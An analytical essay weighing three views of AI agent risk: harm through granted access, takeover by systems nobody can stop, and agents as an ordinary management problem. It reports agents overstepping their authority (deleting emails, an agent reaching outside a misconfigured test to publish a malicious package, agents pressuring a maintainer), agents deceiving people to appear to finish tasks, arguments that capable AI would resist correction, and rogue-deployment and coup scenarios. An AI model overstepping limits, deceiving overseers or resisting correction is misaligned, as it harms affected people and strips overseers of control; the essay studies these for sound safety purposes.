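Someone using a search engine to compile a literature review has to choose the queries, read the papers and write up the results, while a more agentic system needs only the topic. A factory robot may run unattended for months, but Chan and colleagues don't count it as agentic because it does only what its designers specified. The bookkeeping agent at the building-materials firm has all four traits to some degree, and none of them involves getting past a barrier.

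In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argued that the risk to people grows as they cede more control to agents, and that developers should not build the most autonomous ones. Willison later predicted an AI "Challenger disaster", named after the space shuttle lost in 1986, in an interview with Lenny's Newsletter. He expects it to come from agents that can read private data, take in text from strangers and send information out.

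### The argument in five premises

Put together, the case runs as follows.

1. An agent needs less ability to do serious harm with granted access than to break out and stay out.
2. It needs no hidden aims of its own.
3. Owners gain by widening their agents' access, so they will keep doing it.
4. Agents act faster than people can check.
5. Actions under valid credentials look normal in the logs, so people notice the harm late.

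Serious harm through granted access will therefore probably come before serious harm from a system that nobody can stop. Neither Chan and colleagues nor Mitchell and colleagues predict this order. It follows from combining their points, and it depends most on the claim about ability.

### Ability

To escape its owners permanently, an AI would have to copy itself, find computers to run on and resist attempts to shut it down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found only early signs of these abilities. Models could not, for example, reliably pass the identity checks for renting cloud computers. An agent with granted access does not have to pass them, because its owner already has. Escape would also take hardware. Goedecke, in *Powerful AIs might escape containment by releasing themselves as open-weight models*, guesses that a model like Claude Mythos needs twenty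 or thirty high-end chips, and that the owner of the chips would notice. By contrast, the agent that invoiced strangers for $12,350 it had not earned needed only a Stripe account.

The claim that agents will do harm through granted access before they can escape is an empirical one. It is plainly true for small harms but less certain for large ones. An agent with a café's debit card can ruin the café, but a major bank has transfer limits, second signatures and fraud teams. An agent that could defeat all of those might also be able to escape, in which case both dangers would arise at about the same time.

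Events in 2026 have already narrowed the gap. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, compares two cases. In the first, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them during a test and reached other companies' systems, which Bhushan calls a containment failure. In the second, the UK's AI Security Institute ran a security exercise 122 times, and in 10 of the runs agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. The test had given them more access than the task required, so they did not have to escape the sandbox. Bhushan calls this an authority failure. The agents tried to get malicious code into a public software project and pressured its maintainer to accept it, so misusing granted access can also take considerable skill. Still, the premise is about a system that nobody can shut down, and a brief escape from a test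 is far from that.

### Aims

The claim that an agent can do harm without hidden aims is partly true by definition, since a misread instruction or a dishonest owner is enough. But how often well-meant tasks go wrong is a factual question. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects 44 real cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions and builds 286 test tasks from them. Every test task has a well-meaning user and can be finished without overstepping. In one of the paper's illustrations, a user asks which emails she could delete, and the agent deletes some of them itself.

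Agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. They did so more often under the ordinary pressures of the work (23.5%) than when someone had planted malicious text (17.6%), and letting the models reason for longer made almost no difference. The researchers started from known failures and deliberately left the forbidden actions possible, so these rates are not estimates for everyday use, but they do show that overstepping is common without an attacker.

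Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, describe one way an agent can lose a safety instruction. When a session grows too long for the model, the software condenses the earlier text, and an instruction such as "confirm before acting" can drop out of the summary, so the agent carries on without it. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user-reported failures, counted 276 reports of agents taking consequential or hard-to-reverse steps without asking, and 81 of agents asking unnecessarily.

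A sceptic can accept all this and still doubt that it leads to serious harm. Errors are random, and most random errors do little damage, whereas a system with a harmful aim would look for the most damaging action and try again if someone stopped it. The best answer is that a fraudster or a corrupt official can supply the harmful aim and use the agent only for its access and labour. On this answer, granted access is most dangerous when combined with human malice, which is a narrower claim than popular versions of the argument make. TechRadar's *AI can be dangerous without being evil*, for example, emphasises misunderstood instructions.

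### Why owners widen access

Chan and colleagues give two economic reasons for building more agentic systems. Such a system costs less to run because it needs fewer people to direct it. It may also do the job better, because it can find methods its designers would not have thought of. Their example is the Go program AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with the help of a move that baffled human experts. Military rivalry and scientific prestige also encourage people to build more agentic systems.

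This is a prediction about how people will behave, and so far it has held up well. In early 2025 Mitchell and colleagues wrote that technology companies were holding back agents that make purchases on their own, because an agent connected to a bank account could drain it. By November 2026 Andon Labs was routinely giving agents bank accounts and debit cards to start businesses with.

The prediction would be wrong if bad experiences made owners more cautious. Chan and colleagues consider this objection, which draws on evidence that many deployed AI systems don't work. They reply that hype and investment outweigh this deterrent, and that companies have kept deploying flawed systems after earlier failures. The reply is most convincing where outsiders bear the loss. A firm has a strong reason to cut back its agent's access if the agent empties the firm's own account, but much less reason if it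 pesters strangers.

Owners may also come to think broad access is safe because it has not yet caused them harm. Willison (2025) discusses an essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger on the "normalization of deviance", the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for what happens when an organisation breaks its safety rules without consequence and comes to see this as normal. Vaughan developed the idea from the Challenger disaster. Willison worried that nobody would care about the risk of prompt injection until it caused economic harm that made headlines.

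### Speed and ordinary-looking logs

A person who spends thirty seconds on each action can check 960 of them in an eight-hour day. A busy agent can easily exceed that, and a company may run hundreds of agents. The premise about speed is therefore hard to dispute as arithmetic, but its weak point is the assumption that someone has to check every action. A firm could let its agent read anything without review, and hold each payment to a new supplier for a day so that a person can check it. That person would then have only a handful of decisions to make. Many firms have not set up their agents this way. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* that 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off, while only 49% can audit everything their agents do.

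The premise about logs comes from Mitchell and colleagues, who point out that an agent using the same screens as a person can delete files, pose as the user on social media or spend money with a stored card "without setting off any warning systems". Schuett (2026), in *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem*, compares such agents to insiders, whom security teams have found harder to catch than outside intruders because insiders are authorized to be there.

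Actions taken with a valid credential can still be detected. Banks routinely block card payments made with the correct number because the amount or the place is unusual, and a firm can look for odd behaviour by its agents in the same way. Some harms are also obvious. If an agent deletes a live database, customers will complain within minutes. The premise that authorised actions go unnoticed applies best to harms that are harder to spot, such as small overpayments or a slightly wrong rule for ranking benefit claims, which might build up for months.

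### Earlier does not mean larger

The conclusion is only about which harm comes first. Someone could expect an agent to bankrupt a large company in 2027 and an uncontrollable system to appear in 2035, and without contradiction regard the second as by far the more important danger. The order also doesn't settle where money and effort should go, since a later disaster may take longer to prepare for.

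The conclusion also can't be tested until someone says what counts as serious. Agents have already done serious harm if a loss of a few thousand pounds is enough, but not if the threshold is a national emergency. Anyone who sets the threshold that high has to explain how the harm would grow so large. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 agent tools, traces several incidents to tools that let agents take irreversible actions, but describes the wider risks of replacing people with agents on a large scale as mostly theoretical so far.

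### Why better agents can do more damage in total

A simple formula shows what the argument needs:

**expected loss = number of actions × chance an action is wrong × chance it is not stopped in time × loss per action**

The third factor applies only to wrong actions, and the last is the average loss from a wrong action that nobody stops. The table uses invented numbers for a company that runs bookkeeping agents for many small firms.

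| Invented case | Actions a year | Chance wrong | Chance not stopped | Loss per action | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1 million | 1% | 10% | £200 | £200,000 |
| Better model, many more customers | 20 million | 0.2% | 10% | £200 | £800,000 |
| The same, with less checking | 20 million | 0.2% | 30% | £200 | £2.4 million |
| The same, with higher payment limits | 20 million | 0.2% | 30% | £500 | £6 million |

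In the first year, 1 million actions produce 10,000 errors. Staff catch 9,000 of them, and the remaining 1,000 cost £200 each. The new model makes errors a fifth as often, but the company uses it for twenty times as many actions, so the expected loss quadruples. The new model would lower the total loss only if the number of actions grew less than fivefold.

The factors also influence one another. A more reliable agent attracts more customers and gives its owner a reason to check less and raise the payment limits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have greatly increased their use of AI systems because the systems have become more reliable. In the invented example, the changes together multiply the loss by thirty, even though the agent is five times as reliable.

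A larger total loss does not prove that the company made a mistake. In the second row, the expected loss per action has fallen from 20p to 4p, so each customer is safer than before. Human clerks would also have made errors in 20 million transactions, perhaps more than the agents did. To decide whether the agents are worth having, the company would have to compare the losses they cause with the value of their work and with the losses people would have caused.

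The average also hides rare disasters, which matter most to an argument about serious harm. Suppose one action in 100 million causes a disaster. With 1 million actions a year, the chance of at least one disaster is about 1%. If each action becomes five times less likely to cause a disaster, but the agents take 20 million actions a year, the chance rises to about 4%. This calculation assumes that each action's risk is independent, but many agents run on the same model and may share its faults. Disasters would then be rarer than the calculation suggests but worse, because many agents would fail together.

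Owners can reduce any of the factors. Rollback, the ability to restore a system to an earlier state, reduces the loss per action, though *The Law of Stop* (2026) finds that many deployed agents lack it.

### Ruling out the most autonomous agents

Mitchell and colleagues propose a more drastic remedy, based on a scale of five levels. At each successive level, the model controls more of what a program does. The examples in the right-hand column are invented.

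| Level | What the model decides | At the building-materials firm |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | Summarises an invoice on the screen |
| Router | Which of several prepared paths the program takes | Sorts emails into invoices and everything else |
| Tool call | How to run a function, including the details to enter | Fills in the supplier and amount for a payment |
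| Multi-step agent | Which step to take next, and when to stop | Keeps the books all week |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Writes its own program to connect to the bank |

Mitchell and colleagues would rule out the top level, at which an agent can write and run new code. At the four lower levels, developers control the code that the agent can run, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. A top-level agent might create a way around the block that no developer foresaw, and in the worst case it could override human control altogether. Mitchell and colleagues found no clear benefit to outweigh these risks. To show why human control matters, they cite a false alarm in 1980, when US computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were coming. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared the warning systems and found the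 error.

Some people reply that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) would have to be fully autonomous, and could help end hunger or slow climate change. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control over such a system too.

The harder problem is which agents the ban covers. Coding agents write and run new code every day, so if the scale is read literally, the industry has already reached its top level. Mitchell and colleagues also define full autonomy more narrowly, as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", which might exempt a coding agent inside a sandbox. On that reading, however, the ban does little about granted access. The scale measures how much of the program the model controls and leaves out what the tools can reach, so the bookkeeping agent ranks only as a multi-step agent even though it can pay £18,000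 to the wrong supplier or send money to a fraudster.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes an alternative scale based on the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A developer can give the user any of these roles without changing the model or its tools.

Both scales assume that people in the middle levels do what their role requires, which critics of partial autonomy doubt. Mitchell and colleagues themselves write that people are more likely to trust a system wrongly when it is right most of the time. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes users who expect an agent to behave as it did before and use that expectation to decide what to stop checking and how long to leave it alone. The underlying problem, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge identified in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), is that automation leaves people to watch for rare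 failures, which they do badly. In the formula, a fivefold fall in errors brings no benefit if the chance of missing one rises from 10% to 50%.

An approver who clicks "yes" to everything is in practice an observer, and may be worse than one because the firm believes someone is checking. In the tests by Zhang, Li and colleagues, agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that did not. The difference might partly reflect which tasks prompted agents to ask. The simulated user also refused every forbidden action an agent proposed, and never got tired or had other work to do. Usage data is needed to show how closely real users match this.

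## The view that systems nobody can stop are the greater danger

When the bookkeeping agent pays the wrong supplier, the building-materials firm can ask for its money back, take away the payment tool or switch to another model. It may not recover the £18,000, but it still decides what the agent does next. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think the greatest danger comes from systems that people could not control in this way. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything. If they are right, an agent's permissions matter much less than whether anyone builds a superintelligence.

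### Resisting correction

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* divides the development of AI into a "before" and an "after". In a passage quoted in Adler's review of the book, an AI in the "before" period can neither kill everyone nor resist attempts to change its goals. In the "after" period, it could do both. Developers can try again after a mistake in the first period, but a serious mistake in the second might leave nobody to learn from it.

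In *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say that no developer should expect to get an AI's goals exactly right at the first attempt. The best hope is to keep adjusting them, but a smart AI would by default prevent this if it could. *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”*, also in the supplement, gives the example of a pill that makes people want to commit murder. Most people would refuse the pill because they judge it by their current values, not the ones they would have after taking it. An AI would likewise judge a new goal by its current one, and by that standard almost any change is a loss.

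The formula for expected loss treats an agent's errors as accidents, and this assumption fails for a system that resists correction. A careless agent makes mistakes whether or not anyone is looking, so a firm that checks a sample of its payments learns something about the rest. A system that resisted correction would wait to do harm until nobody could stop it. Twenty million correct payments would show that it was careful, but they would be little evidence of how it would behave once it could no longer be stopped.

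The argument assumes that AI systems will have goals stable enough to defend, but nobody has shown that they will. A reviewer for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, considers the book's thesis unproven. The thesis depends on how hard it is to get an AI to want what people intend (alignment), whether a misaligned AI would win, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists.

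### Why narrow permissions would not hold

Like those who worry about granted access, Yudkowsky and Soares expect owners to keep widening it. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* they point out that an AI able to read its user's email and browse the web earns more money than one that can't. But they don't think narrower access would save anyone from a superintelligence. People could bury the computers under a dozen metres of concrete and let nobody near them, but then the AI would be useless, and any channel that let it do something useful would also let it do harm.

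Their example is an AI that may talk to only one person, Alice, and is supposed to produce miraculous new technology through her. No human could have designed the technology, so Alice has to act as the AI's arms and legs, carrying out many steps that she doesn't fully understand. By the usual standards the AI's permissions are tiny, since it can only send messages to one employee.

The AI in this story doesn't have to talk Alice into anything she knows is wrong, though Yudkowsky thinks a smart enough system could do that too. He once played an AI in a private chat with someone who would pay him $20 if he persuaded them to let him out, and they let him out. One person persuading another is fairly weak evidence about machines, but the argument about Alice doesn't depend on it.

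That argument is strongest where people cannot check what the AI gives them, but they often can. The owner of the building-materials firm can compare a draft payment with the invoice, and a computer can check a formal mathematical proof line by line, however capable the system that wrote it. Narrow permissions would therefore still offer some protection with a very capable AI. They would protect people least when the AI was designing drugs or machines, which is the work people most want from a superintelligence.

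Today's agents already widen their access in small ways. For example, an agent at Anthropic looked for other tokens after its login failed. It was trying to finish a task, and its owners could still take the tokens away.

### What weak systems can teach

*Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?* rejects the hope that developers can perfect their safeguards on weak agents and then use them on strong ones, even if progress is slow. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that intelligence has thresholds beyond which a small improvement makes a large difference, but they say their case doesn't depend on this. Sable, the AI that causes the catastrophe in their book's fictional story, is not far beyond human ability. Their case does require critical differences between any AI weak enough to study safely and the first one that people could not stop.

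*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that overseeing a system less smart than its overseers should not be that hard, so success with such systems is to be expected. According to the paper, the difficult case is a system whose work its overseers can't judge.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, described how correcting an AI could go wrong. In a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023), he imagined an AI that wrecks a server. Its developers mark this as bad behaviour and train the AI on the result. The AI might learn to leave servers alone, or it might learn to make sure nobody ever marks its behaviour as bad. Either lesson would have avoided the penalty, and Christiano thought it very unclear which one training would produce. Developers who correct only the failures they can see may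 end up with a system that holds back until it can do something too big for them to correct.

Critics doubt that the change from weak to strong systems is so dangerous. A commenter on *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* accepts that conditions differ once mistakes are fatal, but thinks they might still be alike in the ways that matter, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes focusing on catching and fixing misaligned models, even if nobody can prevent misalignment. This would work only while developers can still fix the models they catch, so it is a plan for the period before systems become too powerful to stop.

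*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* calls an AI takeover plausible but rejects Yudkowsky's confidence in one, which the essay puts at more than 98%. Such confidence is hard to justify. If a takeover needs five things to go wrong, and each is 90% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. That would still be an appalling risk, and most of the case for caution would still hold.

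### Christiano's warning

In November 2026 Christiano, who had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave three public lectures in Toronto. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that he began with "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems with their own goals would be in control on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as helpless as one person trying to stop the US military. He thought the odds were roughly even if development continued as fast as possible.

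Christiano gave a shorter forecast to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a week later, speaking as a private citizen. According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he put the risk of a takeover within a year closer to 10% than to 1%, and well above 10% if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year at the current pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him at length on his main short-term worry, which is that AI systems increasingly do AI research, so each generation speeds up the next.

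He wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which he thinks would take at least months and possibly six to twelve. Otherwise, a company that slowed down for safety might have its models or methods stolen by someone who did not slow down. This proposal has little to do with the permissions of a bookkeeping agent. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that he said "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic. He admitted that few people share his view of a pause.

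Christiano's percentages are one well-informed person's judgement, and events will not test them soon. If no takeover has happened by November 2027, that would not show that a 10% estimate was wrong, because the estimate implies a 90% chance of that outcome. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, observes that Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016, apart from the timing. The underlying argument therefore depends little on how today's agents behave, though Christiano's new urgency does rest on recent evidence. He cited the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month.

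### Rogue deployments at four AI companies

The most direct evidence on whether agents could get out of control comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and explained how they used and monitored them. METR asked whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", which it defined as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It considered whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to do so.

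According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

On motive, METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or appear to finish. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. On opportunity, the companies' monitoring had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, though its quality varied. The best models still had to reason in ordinary language to solve hard problems, so a monitor that read their reasoning was likely to work.

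METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. This supports the claim that breaking out and staying out takes more ability than agents had in early 2026. METR expected that gap to narrow substantially within months.

The finding on motive fits Yudkowsky and Soares's picture less well, because the agents cheated to complete their tasks, not to gain power. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* traces such misbehaviour mainly to training that rewards apparent success on tasks that are hard to grade, but still expects the problem to be catastrophic in the end if nobody solves it. Christiano's 2023 talk suggests how one motive could lead to the other. A system that wanted only high marks would have a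 reason to seize control of whoever gives them.

METR's conclusion covers only part of what could go wrong. Under its definition, an agent that works openly in the job its company gave it is not a rogue deployment, even if it slants the results of safety research or gives managers misleading advice. An agent could indirectly undermine human control in these ways using only the access it was granted. METR also excluded agents at other firms and people who deliberately misuse agents.

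METR stands by its conclusions, but the companies had some influence over what it published. Each could withdraw silently before approving the release of its information, so outsiders cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and left. METR also let the companies redact non-public details, and it left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor very relevant.

They are also nine months old. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Later that month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that abilities useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

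### A rival danger or a first step

Most accounts of a takeover start with access that people have given, so the worry about takeover overlaps with the worry about misuse of granted access. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* emphasises that the agents METR studied were already working with broad permissions on the research and infrastructure behind the next generation of models. A rogue deployment would start from those permissions.

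In Christiano's 2023 scenario, people hand over nearly everything to AI systems before anything goes badly wrong. The systems run factories and investment firms, write most code and do most of the work of catching other AI systems that misbehave. While people remain in control, a system that rebels alone will fail, because the others will stop it or report it. If enough systems come to expect a revolt to succeed, each has a reason to join, as soldiers do in a coup. A war or some other shock could cause this change in expectations. Christiano called these conclusions speculative and put their likelihood at "tens of percent".

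Limits on access matter a good deal in this scenario. Christiano argued that human control becomes less stable the easier a joint takeover would be, so every factory or police force that humans still control makes a revolt less attractive. His 2026 account relies less on AI being deployed so widely. Patel summarises him as saying that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre might have abilities that people could not compete with or control. The most important permissions would then be those that let agents inside a few AI companies change training code and use large numbers of chips.

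The same incident can serve as evidence for both views. Bhushan blamed excessive access when agents pressured a software maintainer in the UK AI Security Institute's exercise. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Christiano used the incident in Toronto to illustrate the danger of takeover. He stressed that the agent treated a human as an obstacle and considered using lies and fake accounts to get past them. Tighter permissions would have stopped that agent without changing how it treated people who stood in its way.

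Calling permissions secondary is therefore reasonable for a system that nobody can stop, but less so for the systems that come before it. Narrower access inside AI companies could delay a takeover or give people more time to notice one. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer, correctly, that a delay doesn't solve the problem. But Christiano's proposal is also a delay, which he values because it would give companies time to improve their security.

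### Harm that comes before any takeover

Yudkowsky and Soares allow that weaker systems will do harm first. In *Will there be warning shots?* they argue that a disaster people survive will almost necessarily come from a much dumber AI than the one they fear, since a superintelligence would not make a clumsy first attempt. They also argue that damage would not grow in proportion to ability, so an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet.

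People who hold this view expect others to draw the wrong lesson from such a disaster. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might say that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build a better AI for defence. If the terrorist had tricked a model into helping, the companies might say the model was too stupid to notice and needed to be smarter. By the same reasoning, a company whose agent emptied its accounts might tighten the payment limits and assume it had solved the problem.

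Engineers can learn from a failure when they understand the machine. After a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts in 1967, NASA traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant pipe. Six of its seven later attempts to land on the moon succeeded. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, AI companies cannot trace a model's misbehaviour to its cause, so they retrain the model until it rarely misbehaves.

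They also doubt that a large shock would make people respond sensibly. Covid-19 did not lead governments to end research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though scientists could not rule out a laboratory leak as its cause. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* considers pandemics, military uses and attacks on infrastructure, and also finds it "quite plausible" that no warning shot will produce an adequate response.

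This may be too pessimistic. Christiano said in 2023 that if the problems he described were real, clear experimental evidence would probably appear in advance, and he hoped fairly mild evidence would be enough. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves allow that a small disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence, if politicians who already wanted one were ready to use the opportunity. They compare this to the US invasion of Iraq after the September 2001 attacks, when officials who already wanted to topple the Iraqi government used the attacks as an opportunity to do so, even though that government had not carried them out.

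## The view that agents are an ordinary problem of engineering and management

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people can keep control of AI without drastic new laws or a breakthrough in alignment. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool, that its effects will take decades to work through the economy, and that much of what made earlier technologies safer will work again. They also call electricity and the internet normal, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. On this view, an agent with too much access would be a familiar kind of management failure.

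### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capability, which is what it can do, from its power, which they define as the ability to change its environment. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anyone could keep a superintelligence from turning capability into power. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect capabilities to keep growing, but think people can stop them from turning into power.

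The building-materials firm's bookkeeping agent becomes more capable if the firm gives it a better model, and more powerful if the owner raises its payment limit. Permissions therefore matter far more on this view than they do to Yudkowsky and Soares.

Ability and power are harder to separate when an agent can use its ability to gain power. The agent that sent invoices because it had reached its email limit did more with its tools than anyone had foreseen, and a very persuasive agent might talk the owner into a higher limit. Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence depends on their prediction that AI will not become much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

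People who hold this view don't want a person to approve every action. They argue that this removes most of the benefit of automation, so either the approver starts approving actions without checking them or a less careful competitor wins. They prefer methods that other industries already use, such as audits, monitoring, automatic cut-outs and least privilege. The management writer Tom Davenport is less hopeful in *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (2026). He argues that people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents, and he would outlaw large swarms of them.

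### Why costly errors slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to give agents access slowly wherever mistakes could do serious harm. They had earlier studied about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most used simple statistical methods that are decades old, partly because complex models are hard to test in advance. For example, in the health software company Epic's own tests, its tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate. In hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the test data already indicated which patients had sepsis.

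The harm that errors can do also limits how fast a system can learn. The program AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, because losing a game harms no one. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because each round had to be safe enough for public roads.

An agent would likewise have to do well at minor tasks before anyone trusted it with major ones. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it, so nobody would put a machine that took orders so literally in charge of anything important.

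This depends on owners knowing how reliable their agents are, which they can't learn from a good demonstration. If an agent has a 90% chance of getting each day's payments right, and the days are independent, its chance of getting through 20 working days without an error is 0.9²⁰, or about one in eight. Narayanan and Kapoor helped write a paper on this problem. According to a summary by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026), the paper proposes measuring reliability separately from accuracy, because reliability lags behind.

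### The case from ordinary security practice

After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar cases. It found three incidents in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. Claude's task was to retrieve a secret in a fictional hacking exercise. Its prompt said it had no internet access, but it did have access because someone had misconfigured the test.

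In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, McKerchar finds nothing new in how Claude got in. It used weak passwords, reused credentials, an exposed debugging page and services that required no login. McKerchar, who works for the security vendor Sophos, concludes that the defences that stop a human attacker also stop an agent.

These were tests, and the weak passwords belonged to outsiders, so the incidents are an imperfect guide to what a firm's own agent might do with the access it holds. The same habits would still help. The bookkeeping agent can't read a locked payroll folder. If it deletes the records of the supplier the firm is in dispute with, the firm can restore them from last night's backup in an afternoon. A firm without a backup could already have lost those records through a clerk's carelessness.

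One of the incidents is harder to fit into this account. Claude found a document that told developers to install a software package that did not exist. It opened an email account, registered with the public site where programmers share such packages, and uploaded a malicious package under that name. Within about an hour, 15 real systems had downloaded it. The models also differed in how they responded to signs that their targets were real. The oldest, Opus 4.7, kept attacking, while the newest stopped. Good passwords would not have made that difference, and McKerchar accepts that a model's training can provide an extra layer of defence.

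In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) largely agree with the security specialists. They write that OpenAI had not protected itself adequately and that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. But they deny that 30-year-old security methods are enough for agents that keep getting more capable. They want more research on control, better tools, and standards for how AI companies run themselves, so that the companies use those tools.

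They also admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. This is awkward because the case for ordinary practice assumes that people follow it, and few companies understand agents better than OpenAI. They take some comfort that the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect the same of any AI weaker than the kind they fear.

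Well-chosen permissions can also fail to capture what the owner meant. Tech Policy Press' *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* points out that users say what they want in ordinary language, while permission settings govern individual operations, such as deleting a record.

### The objection to "going rogue"

If loose settings cause these failures, the failures result from someone's choices, so several writers object to the phrase "going rogue". Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) calls it an unhelpful anthropomorphism that suits headlines and obscures more important issues. Higgins's *There are no "rogue" AI agents* (2026) argues that the phrase excuses companies like OpenAI when their agents do something unexpected that nobody had prevented them from doing.

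*'Going rogue'* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes the researcher Kate Crawford on "accountability laundering", in which the designer, deployer, business customer and user can each say that it is not yet clear who is responsible. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026), an AIhub article, makes a similar point about treating a machine's ability to work unaided as moral agency.

Courts may be less easily confused than the public about who is responsible for an AI agent's actions. *A Warning on Agentic AI* (Mik 2026) reviews an article by Deborah DeMott, who led the drafting of a standard summary of US agency law. DeMott regards an AI agent as a tool that a developer makes and a user deploys, not as the legal agent of either. On this view, how independently the AI agent operates makes no legal difference, and a firm could not defend itself by arguing that its agent had acted alone.

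Some critics of the phrase overstate their case. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, whom Ahmed also quotes, said that the agents in Anthropic's case "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". People told Claude to find the secret, but nobody told it to publish malicious software. Holding the company responsible doesn't make the agent any easier to predict, and the company still needs to know what the agent can do.

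Archer (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, rejects the phrase "going rogue" for a philosophical reason. Archer argues that today's language models continue a plan from within and can't step back to ask whether it still makes sense. On this view, what looks like rebellion is a limit on their intelligence. An agent with a bank account can still do harm this way, because it will keep spending money on a plan it can't see has become absurd.

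### Resilience instead of bans

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose most attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands, such as licences to build it or bans on models that anyone can download. They would rather make society more resilient, meaning better able to limit harm and recover from it. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no way to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, so they would put the main defences where the email arrives. If the building-materials firm phones a supplier before changing the supplier's bank details, it will catch the false invoice whether a person or an AI wrote it.

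In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with the early internet, when self-spreading programs called worms caused billions of dollars in damage and 15-year-olds could take down major websites. Companies responded by paying people to report flaws, testing their software automatically and getting better at distributing repairs. Governments did not respond by restricting access to computers. Unlike these measures, a ban depends on a single barrier, and Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that freely available models are at most a few months behind the best ones.

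They concede that the change was painful and that schools, hospitals and small public agencies are still poorly defended. They also concede that governments have neglected resilience, partly because it needs many bodies to cooperate, while restricting a few companies may need only a presidential order. Their preferred policy therefore depends on a kind of government competence that they find lacking in the United States.

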